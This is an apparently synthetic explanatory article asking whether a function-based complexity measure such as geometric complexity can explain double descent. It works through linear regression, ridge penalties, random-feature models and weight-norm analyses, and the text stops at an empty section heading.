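# Can a Function-Based Complexity Measure Explain Double Descent?

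## What double descent is and what would count as explaining it

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's loss on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak occurs near the size at which the model can just fit its training examples exactly. The pattern drew attention because textbook statistics covers the initial fall and rise but appeared to rule out the second fall.

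Take a dataset of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a model that computes a function $f$. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions on those examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ might be the squared difference between prediction and label. The test loss is the same average over fresh examples that played no part in training. Training pushes down only the first of these, while users of the model care about the second. A model overfits when it lowers its training loss by absorbing accidents of the sample, such as a mislabelled photograph. Those accidents do not recur in new data, so the test loss goes up.

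The classical account relates the two losses to model complexity, meaning how rich a set of functions a model can represent. A model with too few parameters (adjustable numbers) cannot fit the real structure in the data, so both losses are high. Adding parameters lowers both at first. Past some point, the extra parameters fit accidents of the training sample, so training loss keeps falling while test loss rises. Test loss plotted against parameter count is therefore U-shaped, and the practical advice is to choose the model size at the bottom of the U. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Small models err because they are too rigid (bias), and large ones because their predictions depend too heavily on which examples were in the sample (variance). On this view, a model with zero training loss is too complex and should predict badly on new data.

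Neural networks did not behave this way in practice. Engineers routinely trained very large ones to near-zero training loss and got accurate predictions. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed both behaviours on one curve and named it double descent. Test loss follows the classical U up to the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size at which training fits the data (almost) exactly. It peaks there and then falls again, in their experiments typically to below the bottom of the U.

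Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has one output for each of the ten classes, so an exact fit should need about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The peak appeared there, although the networks below that threshold started from the weights of smaller trained networks and those above it from random weights. Random-feature models and ensembles of decision trees showed the same shape, so it is not specific to neural networks. Belkin and colleagues suggested that few people had noticed the peak because it is narrow, and a coarse sweep of sizes can miss it. Practitioners also tend to use early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out data stops improving and often keeps a model from fitting its data exactly.

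### The width experiments of 2019

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the curve in architectures that engineers were using. They varied the width of three kinds of network and kept the depth fixed. The first was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier whose successive blocks have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters; the standard version has $k = 64$. The second was a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN) with the same widening pattern, and the third was a transformer for translation. They trained each network for a long fixed time, which was 4,000 passes through the data (epochs) for the ResNets. In some runs they added label noise by giving each label a set probability of being replaced with a random wrong one before training. They plotted test error, the share of test images misclassified, for the image classifiers and test loss per token for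 the translation models.

| Network | Data | Label noise added | Peak as width grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | none | no, a plateau |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5% to 20% | yes |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | none, 10%, 20% | yes |
| CNN, SGD optimiser | CIFAR-10 | none | no |
| CNN, SGD optimiser | CIFAR-10 | 10%, 20% | yes |
| CNN, Adam optimiser | CIFAR-10 | none | yes |
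| CNN, SGD optimiser | CIFAR-100 | none | yes |
| Transformer | German-English and English-French translation | none | yes |

Every peak appeared at the interpolation threshold. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) all made the training set harder to fit, which moved the threshold and the peak together towards larger models. As a result, over a range of model sizes, transformers trained for translation on 18,000 samples had a higher test loss than those of the same size trained on 4,000.

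To bring these cases under one rule, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced parameter count with what they called effective model complexity (EMC). It belongs to a whole training procedure $\mathcal{T}$, meaning the architecture together with the optimiser and the training time, and it is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal{D},\varepsilon}(\mathcal{T}) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal{T}(S))] \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

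Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, $S$ is a sample of $n$ examples, $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the error on that sample, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.1. They hypothesize that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above $n$, but can lower or raise it when the two are close. Since longer training raises the EMC, the hypothesis also predicts that a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single training run, and they observed this with label noise.

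They acknowledged that the hypothesis is informal. They had no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ and no formal statement of how far "well below" has to be. EMC predicts where test error will peak better than a parameter count does. The limit that matters more for explanation is that test error still peaks when plotted against EMC, and nothing in the definition explains why a procedure that could fit ten times its data should predict better than one that can only just fit it.

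### When the peak appears and when it does not

Label noise is the most reliable way to get a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues thought noise was a proxy for something more general, a mismatch between the task and what the model family can express, which would explain the peaks on CIFAR-100 and in translation with no noise added. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), label noise made the peak stronger and moved it towards larger models, though the paper cautions that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found double descent on modular arithmetic with wrong answers mixed in, across several activation functions, noise levels and optimisers. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise eliminated double descent over training time.

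Ma (2026) ran the most careful recent test, in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*. ResNet18s trained from scratch on noisy labels gave the textbook curve, with a second descent that ended below the first minimum by 0.196 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.658 on a CIFAR-100 subset (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Ma then fine-tuned a pretrained network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small added matrices whose rank sets the size of the adapter. Here parameter counting failed to predict the threshold or the peak. The data were 5,000 images, a fifth of them with wrong labels, and the new output layer alone had 19,300 trainable parameters, so by parameter count the model was past the threshold before the adapter added anything. But training accuracy reached 99% only at rank 24, and test loss peaked at rank 64. When Ma trained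 for 80 epochs instead of 40, the peak moved to rank 32, and with 20 epochs there was no peak.

Training time matters as much for small language models. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The peak became visible only after about 21 epochs for ordinary next-word models, and after about 33 for a diffusion variant, which learns to fill in masked words. When they took each model at its best epoch, the peak was gone.

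Published scaling studies train language models of increasing size and generally show no peak, which any explanation of double descent has to account for. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* about the language-model studies of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and about similar work on vision transformers. They think the likely reason is regularisation, explicit or implicit, including early stopping, and they also doubt that parameter count measures complexity well in non-linear models. They conclude that double descent is an edge case, useful for testing broad theories of generalisation but not a practical problem that needs its own solution.

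Regularisation probably doesn't fully explain why the peak is often missing in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it survived even the best possible early stopping in one clean-label setting, ResNets on CIFAR-100, and the Shakespeare models peaked despite weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A simpler reason is that large language models have mostly been trained on abundant data in a single pass, and a model trained on each passage only once has little chance to fit it exactly. Similarly, Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet may take around a billion parameters, because it has about a million images and a thousand classes. That is more parameters than many networks had at the time.

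The way scaling studies record their results can also hide a peak. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained four kinds of network for many epochs on limited data, conditions that should favour double descent, but saw none. They suggest this is likely because they kept the lowest validation loss of each run, which works like early stopping, and because they spaced their model sizes logarithmically, so a narrow peak could fall between two of them. A published scaling curve without a peak is therefore decent evidence that double descent is no concern under that training recipe, but weak evidence about what the same models would do if trained to an exact fit.

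The second descent is also not always pronounced, and it may not bring the loss below that of the best smaller models. The Shakespeare models showed no pronounced second descent even with weight decay. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), a two-layer transformer trained on 40,000 particle jets had its worst test loss at the threshold and improved beyond it, but never matched the best of the smaller models. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found the same in image generators with 29,000 to 240 million parameters. These models learn to remove noise from pictures, and each training picture comes with many noisy copies, so the peak lies at a much larger size than the number of pictures would suggest. Past the peak, the loss settles above its first minimum because the network approaches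 a function that reproduces the training pictures. Early stopping removed both the peak and the plateau, and large networks then did best.

### Model complexity and function complexity

The results so far put some version of model complexity on the horizontal axis: parameters, width, adapter rank, or the number of examples a procedure can fit. These all describe what a model could do, whereas function complexity describes how complicated the particular function that training produced is.

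A network with a billion parameters and every weight set to zero gives the same output for every input, so its function complexity is as low as it can be. Its model complexity is still enormous, because with other weights it could fit a large dataset of random labels. It has the same parameter count as a trained network of the same size, but its function variability, meaning how much the output changes as the input changes, is zero.

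This distinction suggests a way to resolve the puzzle. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model can have a vast space of possible functions and still generalise well if the model or its training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Belkin and colleagues had proposed a version of this for the second descent. Every model beyond the threshold fits the training data, but a larger model can do so with more functions, some of them smoother than any available in a smaller model. If training tends to find the smooth ones, function complexity falls as model complexity rises. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post that accompanied the 2019 experiments, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000. When fitted by gradient descent, the polynomial passes through every training point and still stays close to the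 true curve.

Ma's experiments are direct evidence that the set of available functions does not determine test loss. A full-rank LoRA adapter can express every weight change that ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers can, yet their test losses differed by about 0.09 nats on the main test network. In a second experiment, Ma froze one of the adapter's two matrices and varied only how unevenly it stretched different directions, which does not change the set of reachable functions. Test loss rose with the unevenness, by 0.065 nats from the mildest setting to the harshest. Model complexity was the same throughout, so the differences must come from which function training found.

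Measuring the function itself has another advantage over measuring the weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that such rescaling can make the loss surface around a solution look arbitrarily sharp or flat. It doesn't affect a quantity that depends only on inputs and outputs, though such a quantity may still fail to explain anything.

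### Three claims a measure could support

"Explains double descent" can mean at least three things, and published measures differ in which of them their evidence reaches.

A measure tracks double descent if it peaks and falls at the same parameter counts as test loss. Showing this requires trained models at closely spaced sizes on both sides of the interpolation threshold, preferably including some settings, such as clean CIFAR-10, where test loss has no peak and the measure should have none either. This is the easiest claim to establish. Several quantities spike at the threshold because of the same near-singular fit, most clearly in linear regression, so a matching peak does little to single out one of them as the explanation.

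A measure folds double descent if test loss, plotted against the measure instead of parameter count, forms a single U-shaped curve. The evidence has to be that plot, and small and large models with the same value of the measure must also have the same test loss. Suppose the measure rises steadily up to the threshold and then falls. Each large model then shares its value with some smaller model from before the threshold, so a perfect fold would give both the same test loss, which cannot be below the first minimum. If the measure falls below its starting value, a U-shaped curve would have high loss there. So a measure that rises and falls this way can fold the curve only approximately when the second descent goes below the first minimum, as it did in Ma's ResNets. An exact fold remains possible when the second descent stays above the first minimum, as with the particle jets.

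The strongest claim is that function complexity causes the test loss. Showing this requires changing the complexity of the learned function while keeping data and model size fixed, and finding that test loss moves as predicted. One could penalize function variability during training, but the penalty can also stop the network from fitting the noisy labels. Ma had this problem with ordinary tuning. Choosing the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time on clean validation data cut the rise in test loss from 0.53 to 0.16 nats, but every model chosen that way had stopped training before it reached interpolation. An experiment that lowers the peak with a smoothness penalty should therefore also report the training loss, since the peak may be lower only because the network never fit the noisy labels.

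## Why the peak appears in linear regression

Linear regression is the simplest model with a peak at the interpolation threshold. Its test error and function variability both have exact formulas, so we can work out on paper whether variability tracks the test-error curve and whether it folds that curve. The derivation below follows *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019). Breiman and Freedman had earlier derived the error below the threshold for normally distributed inputs. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) describes their result and extends the analysis to inputs built from random pieces of a Fourier transform.

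### The minimum-norm solution

Suppose each example has a vector $x$ of $p$ inputs and a label

$$y = x\cdot w_* + \varepsilon.$$

Here $w_*$ is the true weight vector, whose squared length $r^2$ is the signal strength, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $s^2$. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Training on $n$ examples produces an estimate $\hat w$, and the model predicts $\hat w\cdot x$. The model has one parameter for each of the $p$ inputs, so the ratio of parameters to examples is $g = p/n$, and the interpolation threshold is at $g=1$.

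On a new example $x$, the prediction differs from the noiseless answer by $(\hat w-w_*)\cdot x$. The inputs are independent and have variance one, so the square of this error averages to $\|\hat w-w_*\|^2$, the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. This average is the excess test error. The test loss on noisy labels is always higher by $s^2$, so the two curves have the same shape.

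Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training examples. Below the threshold, only one choice of weights does this. Above it, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof that gradient descent reaches the same solution if the weights start at zero. Every gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit in that span. This is an example of implicit regularisation, since nothing in the procedure penalises large weights.

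### How noise gets into the weights

Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and the labels and noise as vectors $y$ and $\varepsilon$. On both sides of the threshold the solution is $\hat w = X^+y$, where $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that returns the shortest least-squares solution. Substituting the labels gives

$$\hat w = X^+X\,w_* + X^+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the part of the true weights that the fit recovers, and the second is what the label noise adds. The noise is independent of the inputs and averages to zero, so the two terms' contributions to any average squared length add.

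The size of the noise term depends on the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ of $X$. Each belongs to one direction in input space, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the squared positions of the training inputs along that direction. Least squares finds the weight along a direction by dividing by $\sigma_i$. Label noise of variance $s^2$ therefore turns into weight noise of variance $s^2/\sigma_i^2$, and in total the noise adds

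$$s^2\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

to the squared length of $\hat w$, where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values. A direction along which the training inputs barely vary has a tiny $\sigma_i$, and the fit needs an enormous weight there to account for the labels.

A single training example is enough to show the effect. The minimum-norm solution is then $\hat w = y\,x/\|x\|^2$, and the noise adds $\varepsilon^2/\|x\|^2$ to its squared length. With one normally distributed input, $x$ is close to zero often enough that the average of $1/x^2$ is infinite. With $p \ge 3$ inputs, $\|x\|^2$ is small only if all of them are near zero at once, and the average of $1/\|x\|^2$ is $1/(p-2)$. This average falls from 1 with three inputs to 1/9 with eleven, so the noise adds less to the squared length when there are more inputs.

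The same thing happens with many examples. In a large problem, the smallest nonzero $\sigma_i^2$ is close to $n(1-\sqrt g)^2$, a standard result of random matrix theory. This approximation equals $0.086n$ at $g=0.5$, zero at $g=1$, $0.0024n$ at $g=1.1$ and $0.17n$ at $g=2$. For normal inputs, the average of the whole sum is $p/(n-p-1)$ below the threshold and $n/(p-n-1)$ above it. In large problems these approach $g/(1-g)$ and $1/(g-1)$, and Hastie and colleagues show that these limits don't require normality.

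The signal term is easier. Below the threshold $X^+X$ is the identity matrix, so the fit recovers all of $w_*$ and the only error is noise. Above the threshold, $X^+X$ projects $w_*$ onto the $n$-dimensional space that the training inputs span. A random $n$-dimensional space within $p$ dimensions captures on average a fraction $n/p = 1/g$ of a vector's squared length, so the fit keeps $r^2/g$ of the signal and loses the rest. Adding the lost signal to the noise gives

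$$\text{excess test error} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s^2 g}{1-g} & g<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\dfrac{s^2}{g-1} & g>1.\end{cases}$$

The second descent occurs because, just past the threshold, the noise term falls faster than the lost signal grows. If $r^2\le s^2$, the error keeps falling towards $r^2$, the error of a model that always predicts zero, but stays above it. If the signal is stronger than the noise, the error dips below $r^2$, reaches a minimum at $g = r/(r-s)$ and then climbs back towards $r^2$.

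### Variability of the fitted function

Geometric complexity is the squared norm of the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input, averaged over a dataset. For the linear function $\hat w\cdot x$, the gradient is $\hat w$ at every input, so geometric complexity equals $\|\hat w\|^2$ on any dataset. The minimum-norm solution therefore has the lowest geometric complexity of all linear functions that fit the training data exactly.

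The expected value follows from the same two terms as before, except that variability contains the signal that the fit keeps, where the excess error contains the signal that it loses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w\|^2 = \begin{cases} r^2+\dfrac{s^2 g}{1-g} & g<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{r^2}{g}+\dfrac{s^2}{g-1} & g>1.\end{cases}$$

Hastie and colleagues state this result for the squared norm. The same noise term appears in both formulas and is the only term that diverges, so error and variability both peak at $g=1$.

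The numbers below, which Hastie and colleagues do not report, come from putting $r^2=1$ and $s^2=0.25$ into the two formulas.

| $g$ | Signal kept | Signal lost | Noise | Excess error (lost + noise) | Variability (kept + noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
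| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Variability follows the error through its peak and the fall after it, until $g=2$. Beyond that, the error starts to rise again while variability keeps falling. By $g=10$ the fit has lost 90% of the signal, so the function is nearly flat and its error is large.

Plotting excess error against variability does not give a single curve. The models at $g=0.5$ and $g\approx1.45$ both have variability of about 1.25, but their excess errors are 0.25 and 0.87. The smaller model's weights are the true weights plus a little noise, whereas the larger model's contain less signal and more than twice as much noise. Variability is the squared length of the weights, which adds signal and noise together. In general, excess error is variability minus $r^2$ below the threshold and variability plus $r^2(1-2/g)$ above it, so the error at a given variability depends on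 the model's size.

Equal-variance inputs are also the most favourable case for the measure. Suppose half the inputs have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01, still with $r^2=1$, $s^2=0.25$ and $g=0.5$. Below the threshold the excess error doesn't depend on the input variances, so it stays at 0.25. But the noise in the weights grows by a factor of 50.5, the average of one over the variance, and variability rises from 1.25 to about 13.6. The fitted function is very steep along the low-variance inputs, but this doesn't increase the prediction error because those inputs barely change. An unweighted gradient includes that steepness in full, so rescaling the inputs can change the measure a great deal without changing the model's predictions.

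### When added inputs carry signal

The model so far has no first descent. Its excess error starts at zero when $g$ is close to zero and rises from there, so the second descent never gets below the best small model. This happens because the model includes every relevant input at every size, and making it bigger only spreads a fixed amount of signal over more weights. That assumption is unrealistic, since in practice a bigger model usually captures structure that a smaller one misses.

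Hastie and colleagues handle this by letting the label depend on inputs the model doesn't receive. If the model's inputs carry a fraction $\kappa$ of the signal, the missing part, $r^2(1-\kappa)$, adds directly to the error. The model can't predict this part, so it also acts as extra label noise, raising the effective noise variance to $s^2+r^2(1-\kappa)$. If $\kappa$ grows with the model, adding inputs past the threshold reduces both the missing signal and the noise in the weights.

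Their example is $1-\kappa = (1+g)^{-a}$, where a larger $a$ means that the first few inputs carry more of the signal. When the signal is stronger than the noise, the lowest error lies beyond the threshold for any $a$ up to $1+s^2/r^2$. This limit on $a$ is sufficient but not necessary. With $r^2=1$, $s^2=0.25$ and $a=2$, the formula gives a double descent curve. The error starts at 1 and falls to 0.93 near $g=0.19$. It is 5.06 at $g=1.1$, then falls to 0.84 near $g=3$ before rising back towards 1.

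The equal-variability comparison reverses in this version. By the same kind of calculation, the models at $g=0.17$ and $g=3$ both have variability of about 0.47, but now the larger one has the lower error, 0.84 against 0.93. So which of two equally variable models has the lower error depends on whether the extra inputs add signal, which we can't determine from variability.

Without label noise ($s^2=0$), a model with access to the whole signal has no peak, since its error is zero up to the threshold and rises gently after it. If the model lacks access to part of the signal, the peak returns. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' suggestion that label noise in their experiments stood in for a mismatch between the task and the model family.

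In a second variant from Hastie and colleagues, the label depends on a small number of hidden variables, and each input is a noisy measurement of them. Adding inputs averages out the measurement noise, so the inputs together determine the hidden variables more precisely. The error then falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many inputs. People usually associate this pattern with large neural networks.

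### Why a ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the average squared training error. Its effect shows up most clearly one singular value at a time. Without the penalty, the fit multiplies the noise variance along direction $i$ by $1/\sigma_i^2$. With it, the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{(\sigma_i^2+n\lambda)^2},$$

which never exceeds $1/(4n\lambda)$ however small $\sigma_i$ gets. The price is that the fit shrinks the signal along that direction by a factor $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+n\lambda)$. Where $\sigma_i$ is tiny this is a very good trade, because the direction was contributing almost nothing but noise.

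For equal-variance inputs the best penalty is $\lambda = s^2g/r^2$, which is 0.275 at $g=1.1$ in the worked example. This penalty reduces the noise multiplier for the weakest direction from about $420/n$ to about $0.03/n$, and the excess error from 2.59 to 0.43. The tuned error rises steadily with model size and has no peak. It is 0.18 at $g=0.5$, 0.64 at $g=2$ and 0.92 at $g=10$. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in large problems, the penalty can be chosen equally well without knowing $r^2$ or $s^2$ by using leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from all the others.

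The penalty must stay away from zero to suppress the peak. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) makes the same point for models in which a quantum circuit turns each input into features. A fixed penalty keeps the error finite, but as the penalty goes to zero, the peak returns where the number of features equals the number of training examples.

Ridge also comes close to testing whether lower variability causes lower error. At $g=1.1$, with the data and model size fixed, the tuned penalty cuts variability from 3.41 to 0.57 and the error falls sixfold. But the penalised model no longer fits its training data exactly, the same problem as with smoothness penalties on networks. Lower variability also helps only up to a point, since raising the penalty past its best value lowers variability further but increases the error.

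In the hidden-variable model, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero when there are many more inputs than examples. The measurement noise in the inputs already acts like a ridge penalty, so adding another only loses signal.

### Random features and the source of the variance

These models matter for neural networks because some very wide networks barely change their weights in training. The output of such a network is approximately linear in the change to its weights, with its initial gradients serving as fixed inputs. Hastie and colleagues caution that this connection covers only this "lazy" regime, and a network that learns its own features may behave quite differently.

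Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, analysed a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values. Training adjusts only the $N$ output weights, with a ridge penalty. This model is one step closer to a real network than linear regression is. It also allows $N$ to change while the data stay the same, whereas adding parameters in plain linear regression also adds input dimensions. They computed the test error in the limit where $N$, the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ all grow in fixed proportion.

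The peak is at $N=n$, and it appears even when the labels contain no noise. In one noiseless example, with three training examples per input dimension and a linear target, the full double descent curve still appeared with a penalty of $10^{-8}$. For any fixed penalty, error was lowest at very large $N$. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best model overall is hugely overparameterised and has a vanishing penalty. This never happens in plain linear regression with equal-variance inputs. Choosing the best penalty at each model size removes double descent here too.

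Mei and Montanari report that both bias and variance diverge at the threshold. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied almost the same model and report that bias is finite there and falls steadily with width. Both are right because they define bias differently. Mei and Montanari count only error from random label noise as variance, so error from an unlucky draw of training inputs or first-layer weights counts as bias. Adlam and Pennington average the prediction over every source of randomness before measuring bias, which seems the better definition if bias should mean a systematic error of the method.

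They then split the variance by source. For two sources, the first-layer weights $P$ and the training data $D$, the part that belongs to their interaction is

$$V_{PD} = \mathbb{V}[\hat y] - \mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid P]\big] - \mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid D]\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $\mathbb{E}$ an average and $\mathbb{V}$ a variance. It is the variance that remains after subtracting what each source explains alone. Earlier decompositions had subtracted the sources one after another, so that the diverging part looked like the fault of the random weights or of the data depending on the order. In the symmetric version neither one diverges alone. Only the interaction does, and splitting the data into inputs and label noise gives two diverging terms. One involves the first-layer weights and the inputs, and the other involves those two together with the noise.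 Label noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it.

The two diverging terms arise only when the weights and the inputs are both random, so averaging over either removes them. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different random first layers (ensembling) therefore eliminates the peak, as does averaging over many training samples (bagging).

This variance measures how much the prediction at a fixed input changes with a new draw of the data or the initial weights, so it is distinct from function variability. In linear regression with equal-variance inputs, the two share a term because the part of the weights that comes from noise makes the function steeper and also differs between training sets. In other settings, the two may not rise and fall together.

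### Test error against weight norm

The idea that the size of the weights matters more than their number is older than double descent. Bartlett argued for it in 1998, and Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, studied how much networks can express when the norm of their weights is limited. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, drew the double descent plot with the weight norm on the horizontal axis for linear regression and random features, using both formulas and simulations.

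For the minimum-norm solution with equal-variance inputs, write $V$ for the expected squared norm. Their formula gives two separate branches:

$$\text{excess test error} = \begin{cases} V-r^2 & g<1,\\ \sqrt{\big(V-(r^2-s^2)\big)^2+4r^2s^2}-s^2 & g>1.\end{cases}$$

The first is a straight line, and the second is a hyperbola with its lowest point at $V=r^2-s^2$. At $V=1.25$ in the worked example, they give 0.25 and 0.87, the same mismatch as before. The pattern is simpler for random features beyond the threshold, where the error rises linearly with the norm and the slope depends on the number of examples but not the number of features. A smaller norm therefore always means a lower error in that regime, which is the strongest result in favour of norm as a measure of complexity.

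*The $\varphi$ Curve* (2025), the NeurIPS version of the paper, summarises this as a curve with a transition at the threshold but no double descent, and says it recovers the classical U shape. That summary is fair if the question is whether the second peak-and-fall disappears. The curve is not a fold in the strict sense, because one norm can still correspond to two errors, one on each side of the threshold.

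The earlier version also states that, at equal norm, the overparameterised model consistently has the lower error. The paper's own formula for equal-variance inputs contradicts this. When there is both signal and noise, the hyperbola lies above the straight line for every value of $V$ where both exist. Whether the statement holds depends on the data. It holds in the paper's random-feature setting, where the importance of successive features falls off as a power law, and it held above for $g=0.17$ and $g=3$, where added inputs carry signal.

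Tuned ridge regression shows another limit of the measure. With equal-variance inputs and the best penalty, Wang and colleagues find that the excess error is exactly $r^2-V$, so it rises as the variability $V$ falls. In the worked example, variability falls from 0.82 to 0.57, 0.36 and then 0.08 as $g$ goes from 0.5 to 10, while the error rises from 0.18 to 0.92. The penalty has removed most of the noise, so what remains in the weights is mainly recovered signal, and a flatter function has a higher error. Wang and colleagues do not claim that this norm is the best measure of capacity.

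The random-feature results also concern the weight norm, which differs from function variability in these models. In linear regression, the weight norm equals the norm of the input gradient. In a random-feature model, the gradient is the sum of each feature's output weight times its first-layer direction, and large terms can cancel. A model with a large weight norm can therefore compute a fairly flat function, so a measure of function complexity has to use the gradient itself.

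## Geometric complexity, the average steepness of the learned function

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) proposed geometric complexity as a measure of how complicated a trained network's function is, and tested whether it follows double descent. It is computed from the slopes of the learned function, and for a linear model it equals the squared length of the weights.

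Take a classifier with $d$ inputs and $k$ classes. Its last step turns $k$ raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Let $f$ be the part of the network that computes the logits. Its geometric complexity over a dataset $D$ is

$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

Each partial derivative is the slope of one logit with respect to one input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and the classifier has 10 logits, so each image has 30,720 slopes, which form the Jacobian matrix $\nabla_x f(x)$. The sum of its squared entries is the squared Frobenius norm, written $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2$. Dherin and colleagues average this over the training images.

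If we add tiny independent random noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every input, the squared change in the logits averages about $\tau^2\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2$. Geometric complexity is therefore the average squared change in the logits per unit of noise variance.

A constant function scores zero, and doubling every logit multiplies the score by four. Recording pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies the score by 65,025, so scores are comparable only between networks whose inputs are scaled the same way.

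A low score can mean that a network has not learned the data. A freshly initialised deep ReLU network scores close to zero because its output is close to zero everywhere, and the score rises as the network learns. Dherin and colleagues trained a small network on ten evenly spaced points of the parabola $y=x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$. The parabola scores about 1.63 at those points, so a smooth network with a much lower score has not yet learned the curve.

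### Arc length and Dirichlet energy

The idea came from an earlier version of the same experiment. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, fitted ten points with a three-layer ReLU network of 300 units per layer. Such a network can draw curves with thousands of linear pieces, but the one it learned was close to the shortest path through the points. That suggested using the length of the curve as a measure of its complexity. For a function on an interval from $a$ to $b$,

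$$\text{length}=\int_a^b\sqrt{1+f'(x)^2}\,dx\;\approx\;(b-a)+\frac12\int_a^b f'(x)^2\,dx,$$

where the approximation is $\sqrt{1+z}\approx 1+z/2$. The last term is the Dirichlet energy, which mathematicians have long used to measure how much a function varies over a region. With many inputs, the volume of the function's graph takes the place of length, and the same approximation gives half the integral of the squared gradient.

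The approximation is good only for gentle slopes. At a slope of 0.5, the exact length per unit of $x$ is 1.118 and the approximation gives 1.125. At a slope of 3, the values are 3.16 and 5.5, so Dirichlet energy penalises steep sections much more heavily than length does. In one dimension, the simplest exact fit is the same under both measures, because straight segments between neighbouring points minimise both.

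Geometric complexity drops the factor of one half and replaces the integral, which weights every part of the region equally, with an average over data points. For a fixed function, the average over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected squared slope at a new input. But a trained network depends on the points it was trained on, so its score on the training set may be lower than its score on new images, just as its training loss is usually lower than its test loss.

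The integral has a different weakness when there are many inputs. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) derives an exact formula for the Dirichlet energy of models that add up products of one-variable curves. The size of each product is the product of the sizes of its curves, so with 30 inputs and curves of size 0.5 it is about $10^{-9}$. The energy multiplies these sizes in pairs, which makes it about $10^{-18}$ unless the slopes are enormous. The model can still fit the training data exactly, because its variation is concentrated around the training points and the rest of the input space is nearly flat. A penalty on the total energy then does little to control the model. The paper instead penalises the energy inside small cubes centred on the training points, a measure that lies between the full integral and the pointwise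 average.

### ReLU networks and a worked example

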